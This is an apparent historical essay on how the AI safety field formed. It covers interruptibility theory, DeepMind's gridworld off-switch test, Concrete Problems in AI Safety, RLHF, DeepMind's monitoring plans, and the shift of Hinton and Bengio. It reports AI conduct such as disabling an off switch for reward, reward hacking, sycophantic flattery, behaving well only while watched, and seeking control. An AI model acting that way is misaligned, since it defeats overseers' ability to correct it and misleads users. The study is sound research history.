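Suppose a robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 6 or fetch a box from outside for a reward of 10. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator makes the robot come back in with no reward. Many learning methods estimate an action's value from the average reward that follows it. Going outside is then valued at (10 + 0)/2 = 5, so the robot learns to prefer staying indoors, even though the operator only wanted to keep it dry.

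Another standard method, Q-learning, scores a step by the best action available afterwards, whether or not the robot takes it. The best action outside is to fetch the box, so stepping out is still worth 10. The robot keeps going out, and obeys when the operator calls it in. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property in general, as long as the interruptions leave the robot enough chances to learn. They also showed how to modify some other methods to get the same result.

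The Institute's researchers had looked for a score that would make a machine accept being switched off, and Russell's group made the machine uncertain about what people want. Orseau and Armstrong made it learn as if nobody would interrupt it again. Such a machine has no reason to resist the operator, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working and would damage the switch if it were in the way.

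### The gridworlds of 2017

A year later Jan Leike and seven colleagues, including Orseau and Legg, published "AI Safety Gridworlds", a set of eight small tests that look like simple computer games. A machine moves around a grid of squares and collects rewards. A second score, hidden from the machine, measures whether it behaved as the designers wanted. A machine that collects high rewards but does badly on the second score has followed its instructions without doing what its designers wanted.

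One test uses a maze to check whether a machine will disable its off switch. The machine earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for each step. The direct path crosses a square where, half the time, the machine is interrupted and stays stuck until the game ends after 100 steps. A button elsewhere in the maze disables the interruption. If the direct path takes 7 steps and the detour by way of the button takes 13, the direct path earns 43 points without an interruption and −100 with one, an average of −28.5. The detour always earns 37, so a machine that simply maximizes points will disable its off switch. A hidden score counts only the games without an interruption, so it is higher for a machine that leaves the button alone (43) than for one that presses it (37).

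Leike and his colleagues tried two well-known learning programs. The one descended from Q-learning ignored the button, as one would expect from the 2016 theorem, and the other learned to press it. Both did badly on several of the other tests, which included avoiding needless damage and behaving the same way whether or not a supervisor was watching. The programs were far too simple to be dangerous, but any student with a computer could repeat the experiments. Nobody could have done that with the Institute's early designs for Friendly AI.

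### Who joined the safety team

Legg led the safety work and supervised recruitment, according to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*, which relies on a 2017 article. Many early recruits came from the small group of researchers who worked on Hutter's theory. Legg thanks Orseau in his thesis. He also thanks Daan Wierstra, Tom Schaul and Alex Graves, who all later worked on DeepMind's mainstream research. Orseau and Mark Ring had shared a 2011 prize from the AGI Conference for two papers, one on the delusion box that Hibbard took up and one on machines that can modify themselves. Leike and Tom Everitt had been Hutter's doctoral students in Australia.

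Other researchers also came from the network. Victoria Krakovna, a statistician from Harvard, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Leike had spent time at Bostrom's institute. In 2017 the team worked with OpenAI on learning from human preferences. Later recruits included Geoffrey Irving from OpenAI, Allan Dafoe from Oxford, and Rohin Shah from Russell's center at Berkeley. Anca Dragan, who had helped develop the Berkeley theory of cooperative learning, came to lead the company's work on safety and alignment.

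Hutter's students could probably have given Legg a small team without the network's help, since they already had a mathematical theory of very capable machines and good reason to ask how such machines might go wrong. But they had some ties to the Institute, which listed Hutter's work among its core readings by 2008, and Leike wrote a paper with two MIRI researchers in 2016. Without the Institute, the team would most likely have started with fewer people and a narrower set of problems, and it would have had no obvious place to recruit from when it wanted to grow.

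### Whether DeepMind mainly sped up AI

Some critics think DeepMind's effect on the pace of AI matters far more than its safety team. The company drew talented people and a great deal of money into the pursuit of general intelligence, and its sale to Google provoked Musk into helping start OpenAI. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 then made caution commercially costly for everyone. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is wartime". If the Institute helped DeepMind get started, it also contributed to the race it feared.

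A common reply is that the race would have come anyway. The image-recognition results that made deep learning famous in 2012 came from Toronto, and the design behind today's language models came from a part of Google outside DeepMind. A later start might also have been more dangerous, because chips would have kept improving. The first company to discover what large models could do might then have advanced very quickly, with nobody on its staff thinking about control.

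That last point is speculative, and delay has advantages of its own, because it gives people outside the companies time to work. The link to OpenAI is the critics' best evidence, since Musk and Hoffman were responding to DeepMind in particular. DeepMind probably brought powerful AI forward somewhat, perhaps by a year or two, and its safety research before 2020 was probably too small to make up for this by itself. Mallaby leans toward thinking a race was inevitable, but the LessWrong reviewer doubts this. Hassabis says competition with China makes it hard to slow down alone, and he told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward.

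### Safety research in 2025 and 2026

The safety group has grown well beyond the few people who wrote the gridworlds paper. In August 2024 it reported that it had grown by 39 percent the year before and by another 37 percent so far that year. In April 2025 Shah, Legg and colleagues published a plan of about 145 pages with two lines of defense. The first is to train a model to pursue what people intend, using other AI systems to help check work that people cannot easily judge. The second, in case that training fails, is to monitor and restrict the model as a company would an employee it did not fully trust.

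In March 2025 the group's interpretability researchers reported that they were cutting back on a popular method for breaking a neural network's activity into understandable parts, because much simpler techniques were better at detecting harmful requests.

The company also publishes rules on which dangerous abilities to test for before it releases a model. In September 2025 it extended them to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Orseau and Armstrong had studied that problem nine years earlier, using the example of a robot handling boxes. Their theorem does not settle it for language models, which can read about off switches and plan how to avoid them.

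## Deep learning researchers as a separate route

Shane Legg worried about superintelligence before he helped found DeepMind. Most of the people who made deep learning work did not share that worry, but their systems kept failing in ways they hadn't expected. If those failures alone would have led them to safety research, the field could have formed without the Singularity Institute or Russell.

### Failures that engineers found for themselves

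Deep learning researchers studied some failures because they ran into them. In 2013 Christian Szegedy, a Google researcher, and his colleagues found that changing a photograph of a school bus too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network label it an ostrich. Thousands of papers on such "adversarial examples" followed, and researchers could find the problem interesting without fearing superintelligence. In 2015 Google's photo service labeled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and embarrassing failures like this helped research on fairness grow.

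Dario Amodei, a physicist by training, worked on speech recognition at Baidu. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), he told Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, that a system trained on clean recordings of unaccented American speech could transcribe such speech almost as well as a person but do terribly with accents or background noise. After he moved to Google, the gorilla error, in which Google Photos labeled Black people as gorillas, strengthened his impression that accurate systems can still fail unpredictably. He grew more concerned when he began working on reinforcement learning, because a program that controls machinery can do more damage than one that transcribes speech.

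At the end of 2016 Amodei and Jack Clark, by then both at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

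That is a small-scale version of Wiener's bottle factory, and an engineer could have noticed it without having read Wiener or Yudkowsky. But people who saw such failures mostly treated each one as a separate fault. When Amodei looked for earlier work, he found it scattered across largely unrelated parts of the literature. Conn, who introduced the interview, had noticed something similar at four White House meetings on AI in 2016, where researchers insisted that only near-term issues deserved attention and then described their own work in terms of control, transparency and bias.

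### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gathered the scattered work into one list. It covered accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior that comes from poor design. Its running example was an office-cleaning robot.

1. **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
2. **Reward hacking.** The robot earns points for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
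3. **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but it can't ask people about every object.
4. **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out different ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
5. **Distributional shift.** The robot learned to clean on a factory floor, and the harsh chemicals it used there ruin an office.

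Side effects and reward hacking come from a badly chosen goal. Oversight is difficult when designers have the right goal but it is impractical to check often whether a robot is meeting it. Even with the right goal, a robot can cause accidents while it is still learning (unsafe exploration) or when it operates somewhere different from where it learned (distributional shift).

Side effects show why these problems are hard. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 for each step. The straight path takes 4 steps and scores 6 points, but it runs through a vase. Going around the vase takes 6 steps and scores only 4, so the robot goes straight and breaks it.

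A penalty for broken vases wouldn't cover the many other things in the room, so the designers might instead subtract 3 points for anything, apart from the box, that has changed since the robot started. The straight line is now worth only 3 points, so the robot goes around. But if someone sets down a cup of coffee in the meantime, that also counts as a change, and the robot gains a net point by spending two steps to take the coffee away.

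A better rule compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The coffee would be there either way, so the robot leaves it alone. But Amodei and colleagues pointed out that standing still can be harmful when the robot is carrying something heavy. The result also depends on how the designers describe the room. For example, they could describe a spinning fan as never changing or as constantly changing.

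In 1994, Weld and Etzioni had asked users to list the conditions a machine should protect. Amodei and colleagues proposed replacing that list with a general measure of change. They cited the 1994 paper, but for the idea of a low-impact machine they cited Stuart Armstrong, who had asked on LessWrong in 2012 for help with the mathematics. In their section on reward hacking, they cited Bill Hibbard and proposed more realistic versions of the delusion box. They thus drew on the network's work for problems they presented as ordinary machine learning.

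"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately kept its distance from earlier work on superintelligence. It argued that people can discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can lead to needless speculation. It described MIRI's work as more philosophical than its own and not much concerned with modern systems. MIRI nonetheless called the agenda "very promising".

Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei later started, published a conversation among its founders in which one of them remembers the paper as "almost a kind of political project". This founder recalls talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, to build support for releasing it. The paper was meant to list problems that people already considered reasonable, under the names of credible authors from several institutions. The founder doubts that they chose the right problems.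 But a graduate student could now work on safety without having to defend a theory of superintelligence, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), DeepMind's set of small tests, took its problem of side effects directly from the list.

### Where the authors' concern came from

Amodei told Baum that he had known about Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work for a while. He found it thought-provoking but wanted to stick to systems that people were building or would soon build. In October 2013, Yudkowsky told three visitors, Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, that he needed to write down a list of open problems. Less than three years later, Amodei and Steinhardt wrote such a list with four co-authors.

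Paul Christiano had the closest ties. He had worked on mathematics with the Institute since its first workshop, and one of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants supported his work on the paper. Amodei and colleagues also credit informal essays by Christiano and Steinhardt as an inspiration.

Less is on record about Chris Olah. In the announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real research. He had met Amodei at 19, on his first visit to the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2012 he received a fellowship from Peter Thiel, one of the Institute's main donors. The fellowship is weak evidence of any influence, because Thiel gave them to young people with all sorts of projects.

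Of these four, John Schulman has the weakest documented connection to the network. He got interested in AI in high school, read a standard textbook, and was persuaded by Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil, who also influenced Joy and Legg, held these ideas before the Institute existed, although he later helped start its conference. Schulman co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before he finished his doctorate at Berkeley, and went on to lead the team that developed ChatGPT, according to Manke, who interviewed him for the university.

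In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a blog post about the paper of the same name, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy, but did not say which. Open Philanthropy took most of its past disclosures of such ties off its website in 2017, partly to protect people's privacy, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*.

The paper is therefore poor evidence that deep learning researchers reached these concerns independently. Engineers supplied many of its examples of failures, but the belief that these failures belong together and would become more serious as machines improved could also have come from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. At least two of the paper's authors had discussed that belief with Yudkowsky.

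OpenAI has a similarly mixed history. Elon Musk and Sam Altman had both publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before they founded it with Schulman and others. It soon offered safety work to people who lacked the mathematics for MIRI's research. Another Anthropic founder, an engineer, recalls asking around in 2016 how to help with AI safety and being told that it required being "super good at decision theory". OpenAI replied that engineering skills were enough.

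But safety was a small part of OpenAI, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, noted that most of the organization's work was on advancing AI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, which gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board and a share in overseeing its safety work. He later married Amodei's sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had justified its interest in AI partly by arguing that researchers could already work on important technical problems. Amodei's list of problems made that argument easier to believe, and by 2017 the network's money was in turn supporting the engineers' work on such problems.

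### Learning from human preferences, 2017

That June, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach a machine a goal that nobody can write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted people to be able to train a machine by recognizing good behavior, without having to demonstrate it. A person can't show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, for example, but can tell which of two attempts looks better. The method repeats four steps:

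1. The machine acts in a simulated world or a video game.
2. A person sees two clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher rewards to the clips that people prefer.
4. The machine practices to get as much of this predicted reward as it can.

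The third step uses a formula similar to the one used for chess ratings. If the predictor gives clip A a total reward of *a* and clip B a total of *b*, the probability that a person prefers A is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, the probability is about 73 percent. People sometimes press the wrong key, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the figure to 71 percent. If the person picks B, training moves the predictor's rewards in B's favor.

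The researchers trained several predictors at once and asked people mainly about clips on which the predictors disagreed. People had to judge less than 1 percent of what the machine did. With 700 comparisons, the machine nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, without access to the real reward. It learned the backflip from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

The method did less well on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. It beat ordinary training at a driving game, probably because people rewarded it for getting closer to other cars and not only for passing them, but it never got past the first level of Q\*bert. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of human time, which would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. The computing cost about $25, so human judgment was no longer much more expensive than computing.

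In one test, a program with access to the real reward replaced the human judges and made all its comparisons at the start of training. A machine trained this way to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward predictor had captured only part of the real reward, and the machine was trained to maximize only that part. Adding new comparisons during training corrected the problem.

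Christiano and colleagues said that their 2017 work addressed a concern about misaligned goals, for which they cited Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems*. But their method came from a different line of research. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, computer scientists in France, had been teaching machines from human rankings since 2011, on much simpler tasks. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, treats the 2017 work as an extension of that research to deep learning. Somebody else would probably have made the same extension, but the people who did it first included Christiano, Leike, Legg and Amodei, who all had safety in mind.

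### The commercial demand for obedient models

The method became important once researchers applied it to language models. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could write fluently, but it had learned to continue text, not to follow instructions. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old, which few customers would pay for.

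OpenAI's solution, InstructGPT, appeared in early 2022. About 40 contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's answers. As in 2017, OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward predictor, then trained the model to score well on it. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This gave companies a strong reason to use the technique.

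Google researchers made some progress toward models that follow instructions while trying to improve capability, with no safety motive. In 2021 Jason Wei and colleagues rewrote more than 60 existing language datasets as instructions and trained a model on them. The model became much better at following instructions for tasks it had never seen, and the method needed no human rankings. Companies would therefore very likely have developed models that follow instructions even if Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Christiano had never worked on AI.

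Companies also have a commercial reason to solve other problems on Amodei's list. Customers won't buy a cleaning robot that rips open cushions to look for dust. Developers of software for reading medical scans have had to build extra models to check that an image shows the right part of the body, because the main model can't detect when it shows the wrong one.

Commercial pressure works best on faults that customers can see and dislike. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with almost anything. The company had trained the model to please users by giving extra weight to their thumbs-up ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the flattery was absurd enough for people to complain. Milder flattery might have raised sales. Customers would have no reason to complain about a model that behaves well only while it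 is observed until it did serious harm, so research on that kind of failure needs people who expect it before it happens.

The Anthropic founders recall that they wanted larger language models at OpenAI partly because the existing ones were not intelligent enough to learn from human feedback, which they saw as a safety method. Without the network, the products whose faults created the commercial demand might therefore have arrived later.

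### A student in Montreal

David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, gives the clearest account of what deep learning researchers thought. In *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), he describes taking Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks in late 2012. He had assumed that machines with human abilities were about a century away. By the end of an afternoon, he thought they might be a couple of decades away, and he decided to join a deep learning group.

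Krueger's alarm came partly from what neural networks could do, as this route requires. But a Kurzweil admirer he met at college in 2007 had already convinced him that AI would be the most important event in history. He feared that competition would push people to replace themselves with machines. He also knew that people in "obscure corners of the internet" were making similar arguments, which he thought were pretty good and which had at least reinforced his worry.

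In 2013 Krueger began a master's degree in Montreal, a leading center for deep learning, with Yoshua Bengio as one of his supervisors. He expected that the experts either had good reasons for not worrying about AI, looked forward to it replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about it. With a few exceptions, they hadn't really thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

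Bostrom's *Superintelligence* forced deep learning researchers to discuss the dangers of AI. Krueger thinks they engaged only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. Bengio attributed the concern to people reading too much science fiction, and went on Canadian radio to play down the danger. Around that time he also argued that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. When he sent the radio broadcast to his group's mailing list, Krueger objected, and the argument ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

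Russell co-wrote the field's main textbook, but Krueger remembers colleagues dismissing him as a specialist in "good old-fashioned AI", the methods that deep learning was replacing. He had little authority in a laboratory whose members believed those methods had failed.

By 2016 politeness had mostly replaced the mockery. Krueger gives some of the credit to *Concrete Problems* and to the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine learning conference. Bengio now accepted that a few people should think about the danger, though he considered other problems more pressing. Andrew Ng, another prominent deep learning researcher, still compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Strangers at conferences who heard that Krueger was trying to stop AI from killing everyone would say "that's cool" and describe their own work on computer vision.

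This is one man's memory of a dispute in which he took a side, but other people's recollections agree with it. An Anthropic founder says that in 2014 there were "some things you couldn't say". Krueger later told a committee of the Canadian parliament that human extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. Such a taboo would have kept many people from investigating what they saw in their own systems.

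A few safety researchers say they started without the network. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and then DeepMind, says he began before he had read *Superintelligence*. He knew of MIRI but disliked its approach. His background was in numerical computing, where programmers expect every calculation to contain small errors. His motive may have been independent, but other researchers soon influenced his work. He says he learned a great deal from others as soon as he began, and never held views of his own for long without discussing them with Christiano.

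Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, also came to take such warnings seriously, but more slowly. In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner to discuss the risks of GPT-2, and Carlini attended on Google's behalf to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He was right that GPT-2 would do no damage, but he writes in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that he was right for the wrong reasons, because the model was too incompetent to hurt anyone. He now thinks the people who warned about later systems had the better argument.

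### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best candidates for researchers who came to worry about AI late and independently of the earlier warnings. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, so colleagues could not credibly call them outsiders or holdovers from an older kind of AI.

Hinton never had much faith that people could control a superintelligence. At a meeting in London in 2015, a *New Yorker* reporter heard him tell Bostrom that he did not expect one before 2070. When the reporter asked about control, Hinton said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, though he named a baby and its mother as an exception. He kept working because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

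In May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely. He had changed his mind about timing, and now thought machines might surpass people within 5 to 20 years instead of 30 to 50. He gave these reasons:

- Thousands of identical copies of a neural network can each learn from different data, then combine what they have learned by averaging their connection strengths. People have to explain things to one another in sentences, which is far slower.
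- A language model with perhaps a trillion connections knows much more than any one person, whose brain has about 100 trillion. Its way of learning may therefore be better than the brain's.
- One of Google's language models could explain why a joke was funny, which he had treated as a test of real understanding.

Hinton came to see the advantage digital minds have in sharing knowledge through his own research on computers that imitate the brain's low use of energy. He realized that such machines would lose the ability to share what they had learned. Bostrom had listed the ease of copying digital minds and sharing their memories as an advantage in 2014. Hinton also argued that a capable machine might escape control because gaining more control is a useful step toward almost any goal, an argument Omohundro had published in 2008.

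After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, Bengio was surprised by how well it handled language. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. In 2023 he estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence, and saw that nobody knew how to make such a system safe. He has said he thought of his young grandson and could not be sure the boy would have a future. He admitted that he had heard the warnings earlier and looked away, partly because researchers want to feel good about their work.

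Both men signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety published it, and Krueger says he came up with the idea for it. Since then Hinton has mainly contributed his reputation, which grew further when he won a Nobel Prize in 2024. He supported a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed, and has urged companies to spend about a third of their computing power on safety. In 2025 he suggested building machines with something like maternal instincts, the exception he had mentioned ten years earlier. In 2001, Hibbard had compared a safe machine to a loving mother.

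Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, in which about 100 experts reviewed the evidence on AI safety for governments. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal. Its main project is "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals. One use would be to check the plans of other AI systems.

Suppose an AI agent asks to change the settings of a power grid, and Scientist AI assigns probabilities of 90 percent and 10 percent to two theories of how the grid works. The change has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a blackout under the first theory and a 30 percent chance under the second. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 30, or about 3.1 percent. If the operators accept at most 1 percent, Scientist AI blocks the change, while a system that used only the more probable theory would allow it.

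Bengio's proposal resembles the tool that Karnofsky recommended in 2012 and has some of the same problems. Someone still has to define harm, and a rival can leave out the checker to save time. But Bengio also explains how such a system should handle doubt, and he has a laboratory to test it.

### How much the old arguments had prepared

Bengio and Hinton changed their minds when language models made the danger seem near, not because of an argument. Bengio had heard Krueger's case at length around 2015, and Hinton had talked to Bostrom, but their views changed only about eight years later. This suggests that some leading deep learning researchers would still have become alarmed once machines were good enough, even without the Institute or Bostrom. The idea that a machine might seek control to reach its goal is also simple enough for someone like Hinton to work out in an afternoon. But LeCun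 saw the same systems and called the fears of extinction absurdly exaggerated, so alarm was not automatic.

The old arguments mattered more for what happened next. In a May 2023 essay on how AI systems might go rogue, Bengio discussed wireheading and machines that protect themselves as a means to some other goal, ideas that others had already proposed. Within months, a statement was ready for him to sign, and organizations already existed to publish it. LawZero's first backers included Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and a foundation created by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Bengio's reputation would have raised money anyway, but the donors who gave so quickly had worried about superintelligence for years.

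Even the timing of Bengio's alarm depended partly on the network. ChatGPT, which shocked him, came from OpenAI, which Musk and Altman had started partly out of fear of superintelligence. OpenAI trained it with the method that Christiano and Leike had developed for safety. Without the network, a similar product would probably still have appeared, since Google and others were also building large language models, but Bengio might have become alarmed later.

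## How much later the field would have formed

The routes through Russell, DeepMind and deep learning researchers all drew on the network, but each also had sources of its own. To estimate the delay without the Singularity Institute, it helps to know how often people independently discover what someone else would have found first, a question sociologists have studied for a century.

### Multiple discovery

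Their main evidence is the "multiple", a discovery that two or more people make independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection, so biology would presumably have had the theory even if Darwin had drowned on his voyage. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 multiples. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys of hundreds of important technologies, which found that two or more teams had invented almost all of them at nearly the same time.

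In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1963) argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers work on the problem. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he held that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries that more than one person could make independently. For example, many of the chemist Henry Cavendish's findings were still unknown when he died, and other scientists rediscovered them.

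By this standard, the fear of uncontrollable machines was bound to occur to people. Butler expressed it in 1863 and Wiener in 1960, and Posner seems to have reached a version of it independently in 2004. But Merton attached conditions that matter more for research programs than for ideas. Historians know who solved a problem but rarely know how many others tried and failed. If only a few people are working on a problem, he warned, a solution may be "anything but inevitable" for some time. In the 2000s, very few people were working on how to control a superintelligence.

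He also pointed out that a published discovery can be ignored until someone makes it again. Repeated discoveries are therefore useful because each gives the idea another chance to be heard. Good's 1970 call for an association to study the dangers needed several such chances.

In Merton's view, a genius does the work of many less talented scientists, who would eventually make the same discoveries between them. On this view, Yudkowsky could have been unusually important and still replaceable by some combination of people like Bostrom, Omohundro, Hibbard and Wei Dai. They would have taken longer, and somebody would have had to bring their work together.

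### Discoveries with a shared source

Counting independent discoveries of the same idea can mislead, because the discoverers may have had more in common than it seems. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton, in *English Men of Science*, thought simultaneous discoveries showed that people had drawn on "a common but hidden source". The historian Brooke notes that Darwin and Wallace both came from a Britain full of industrial competition, and both remembered Malthus's essay on population at a critical moment. Wallace's success therefore shows that biology could have done without Darwin, but not that it could have done without Malthus.

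Warnings about AI have shared sources too. Turing took up Butler's idea, Good had worked with Turing, and Vinge quoted Good. In the next generation, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were on the same mailing list, Tallinn read Yudkowsky, and Musk read Bostrom. Five people who came to worry about superintelligence through such connections may therefore be weaker evidence of inevitability than two who did so independently.

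Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested whether multiples are independent. Merton's model implied that the number of people who make each discovery should follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by independent events that happen at a steady average rate, in which large clusters are rare. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that later researchers tended to cite in place of the work those papers built on, and grouped the ones that had displaced the same predecessor. They found far more large groups than the Poisson model predicts. Merton's own 264 cases were distributed the same way.

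Li and colleagues still concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable, and that funding and institutions affect how and when they come. Their best example is DNA, where Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling also rejected Linus Pauling's mistaken triple helix in 1953, so scientists could have found the structure without James Watson and Francis Crick. But their sample includes only breakthroughs that were made, so it can't show how many possible ones were missed.

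In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy examined how often researchers find that somebody else has reached their result first. Surveys and databases suggest a chance of about 2 to 3 percent per project. If a project takes a year and the rate stays constant, the chance that nobody else publishes an ordinary paper's result within 20 years is between 0.97^20 and 0.98^20, or 54 to 67 percent.

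Important problems attract more people, which raises the chance that someone succeeds. If that chance is 10 percent each year, the probability that nobody succeeds in 20 years falls to 12 percent. Clancy concluded that the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance is clear only afterwards. The importance of controlling superintelligence was not yet clear in 2009, when most of the AAAI panel doubted that it was a serious problem. By 2023 it was much easier to see. The chance that somebody new would start a research program was therefore probably small in the 2000s and much larger once deep learning began to advance quickly.

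### Bostrom's route

Nick Bostrom is the person most likely to have started the field if the Institute had never existed. He studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI in Gothenburg, then physics and computational neuroscience. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and by 2001 he was writing about existential risks, including machine intelligence. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) describes how he found a patron. While Bostrom was a postdoc at Oxford, the philosopher Julian Savulescu told him that James Martin, a wealthy computing entrepreneur who had already put Bostrom in a documentary, planned to fund research on the future there. Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraisers, and in 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

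The Singularity Institute had no part in this. Martin's Oxford school went on to provide 60 percent of FHI's funding until 2016, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of FHI's first researchers. But FHI did not begin as an AI safety institute. It had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and its first large project, for the European Union, was on the ethics of improving human abilities. The staff sometimes worked on less relevant subjects because academic funders would pay for them.

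AI became FHI's main subject almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. He circulated an early manuscript in January 2011 at FHI's first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind also spoke. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong as a technical safety researcher in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. In September 2013, a month after his panel in Beijing, Stuart Russell gave the keynote at another FHI conference.

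The chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014). It opens with a fable about sparrows who go looking for an owl's egg, hoping that a tame owl will help them build nests. One sparrow thinks they should first learn how to tame an owl, but the others ignore him. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said he had wanted to draw attention to the risk and make some progress on the problem. In *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky calls the book the original book-length introduction to alignment theory.

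After the book came out, Musk made a donation that Ough describes as the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million of the grants it funded. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The book was only partly responsible, because deep learning was producing startling results in the same years. People who noticed those results, including a few very rich ones, had the book to read.

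### How far Bostrom depended on Yudkowsky

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been exchanging ideas since the 1990s. In 1998 they discussed how fast to pursue superintelligence, given that about 150,000 people die every day. Bostrom said that those deaths had to be weighed against all the minds that might ever exist. Yudkowsky answered that, after a wait of billions of years, the chance of success mattered more than a delay of centuries. In 2003 Bostrom published an argument for caution that combined the two points.

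*Superintelligence* draws on Yudkowsky's work more than that. Many of the terms and arguments in its chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion appear to come from his online debate with Robin Hanson, and the book discusses coherent extrapolated volition at length. But Bostrom's interest in the subject, his post and most of his early funding came from elsewhere.

Bostrom and FHI also helped Yudkowsky. Sandberg counts the launch of *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky blogged before LessWrong, among FHI's early achievements. FHI's conference and book on global catastrophic risks gave Yudkowsky an academic audience in 2008, and Ough thinks his ideas entered the university with his later paper with Bostrom. Each man made the other more influential, so historians cannot simply divide the credit between them.

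Without Yudkowsky's influence, Bostrom would very likely still have written a book about existential risk. It is less certain that its chapter on AI would have grown into a second book. It seems more likely that he would have written a thinner version of that second book, perhaps two to four years later than he actually did, than that he would not have written it at all.

### Three removals

If the Singularity Institute alone had never existed, the field would still have had FHI, Russell and the first deep learning results. It would have lost the Singularity Summit, the visiting fellows, the mathematics workshops and the 2014 list of open problems. It might also have lost Tallinn, who came to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays, although Yudkowsky might have written them anyway. Bostrom would still have reached rich readers, but fewer trained people would have been available when the money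 came.

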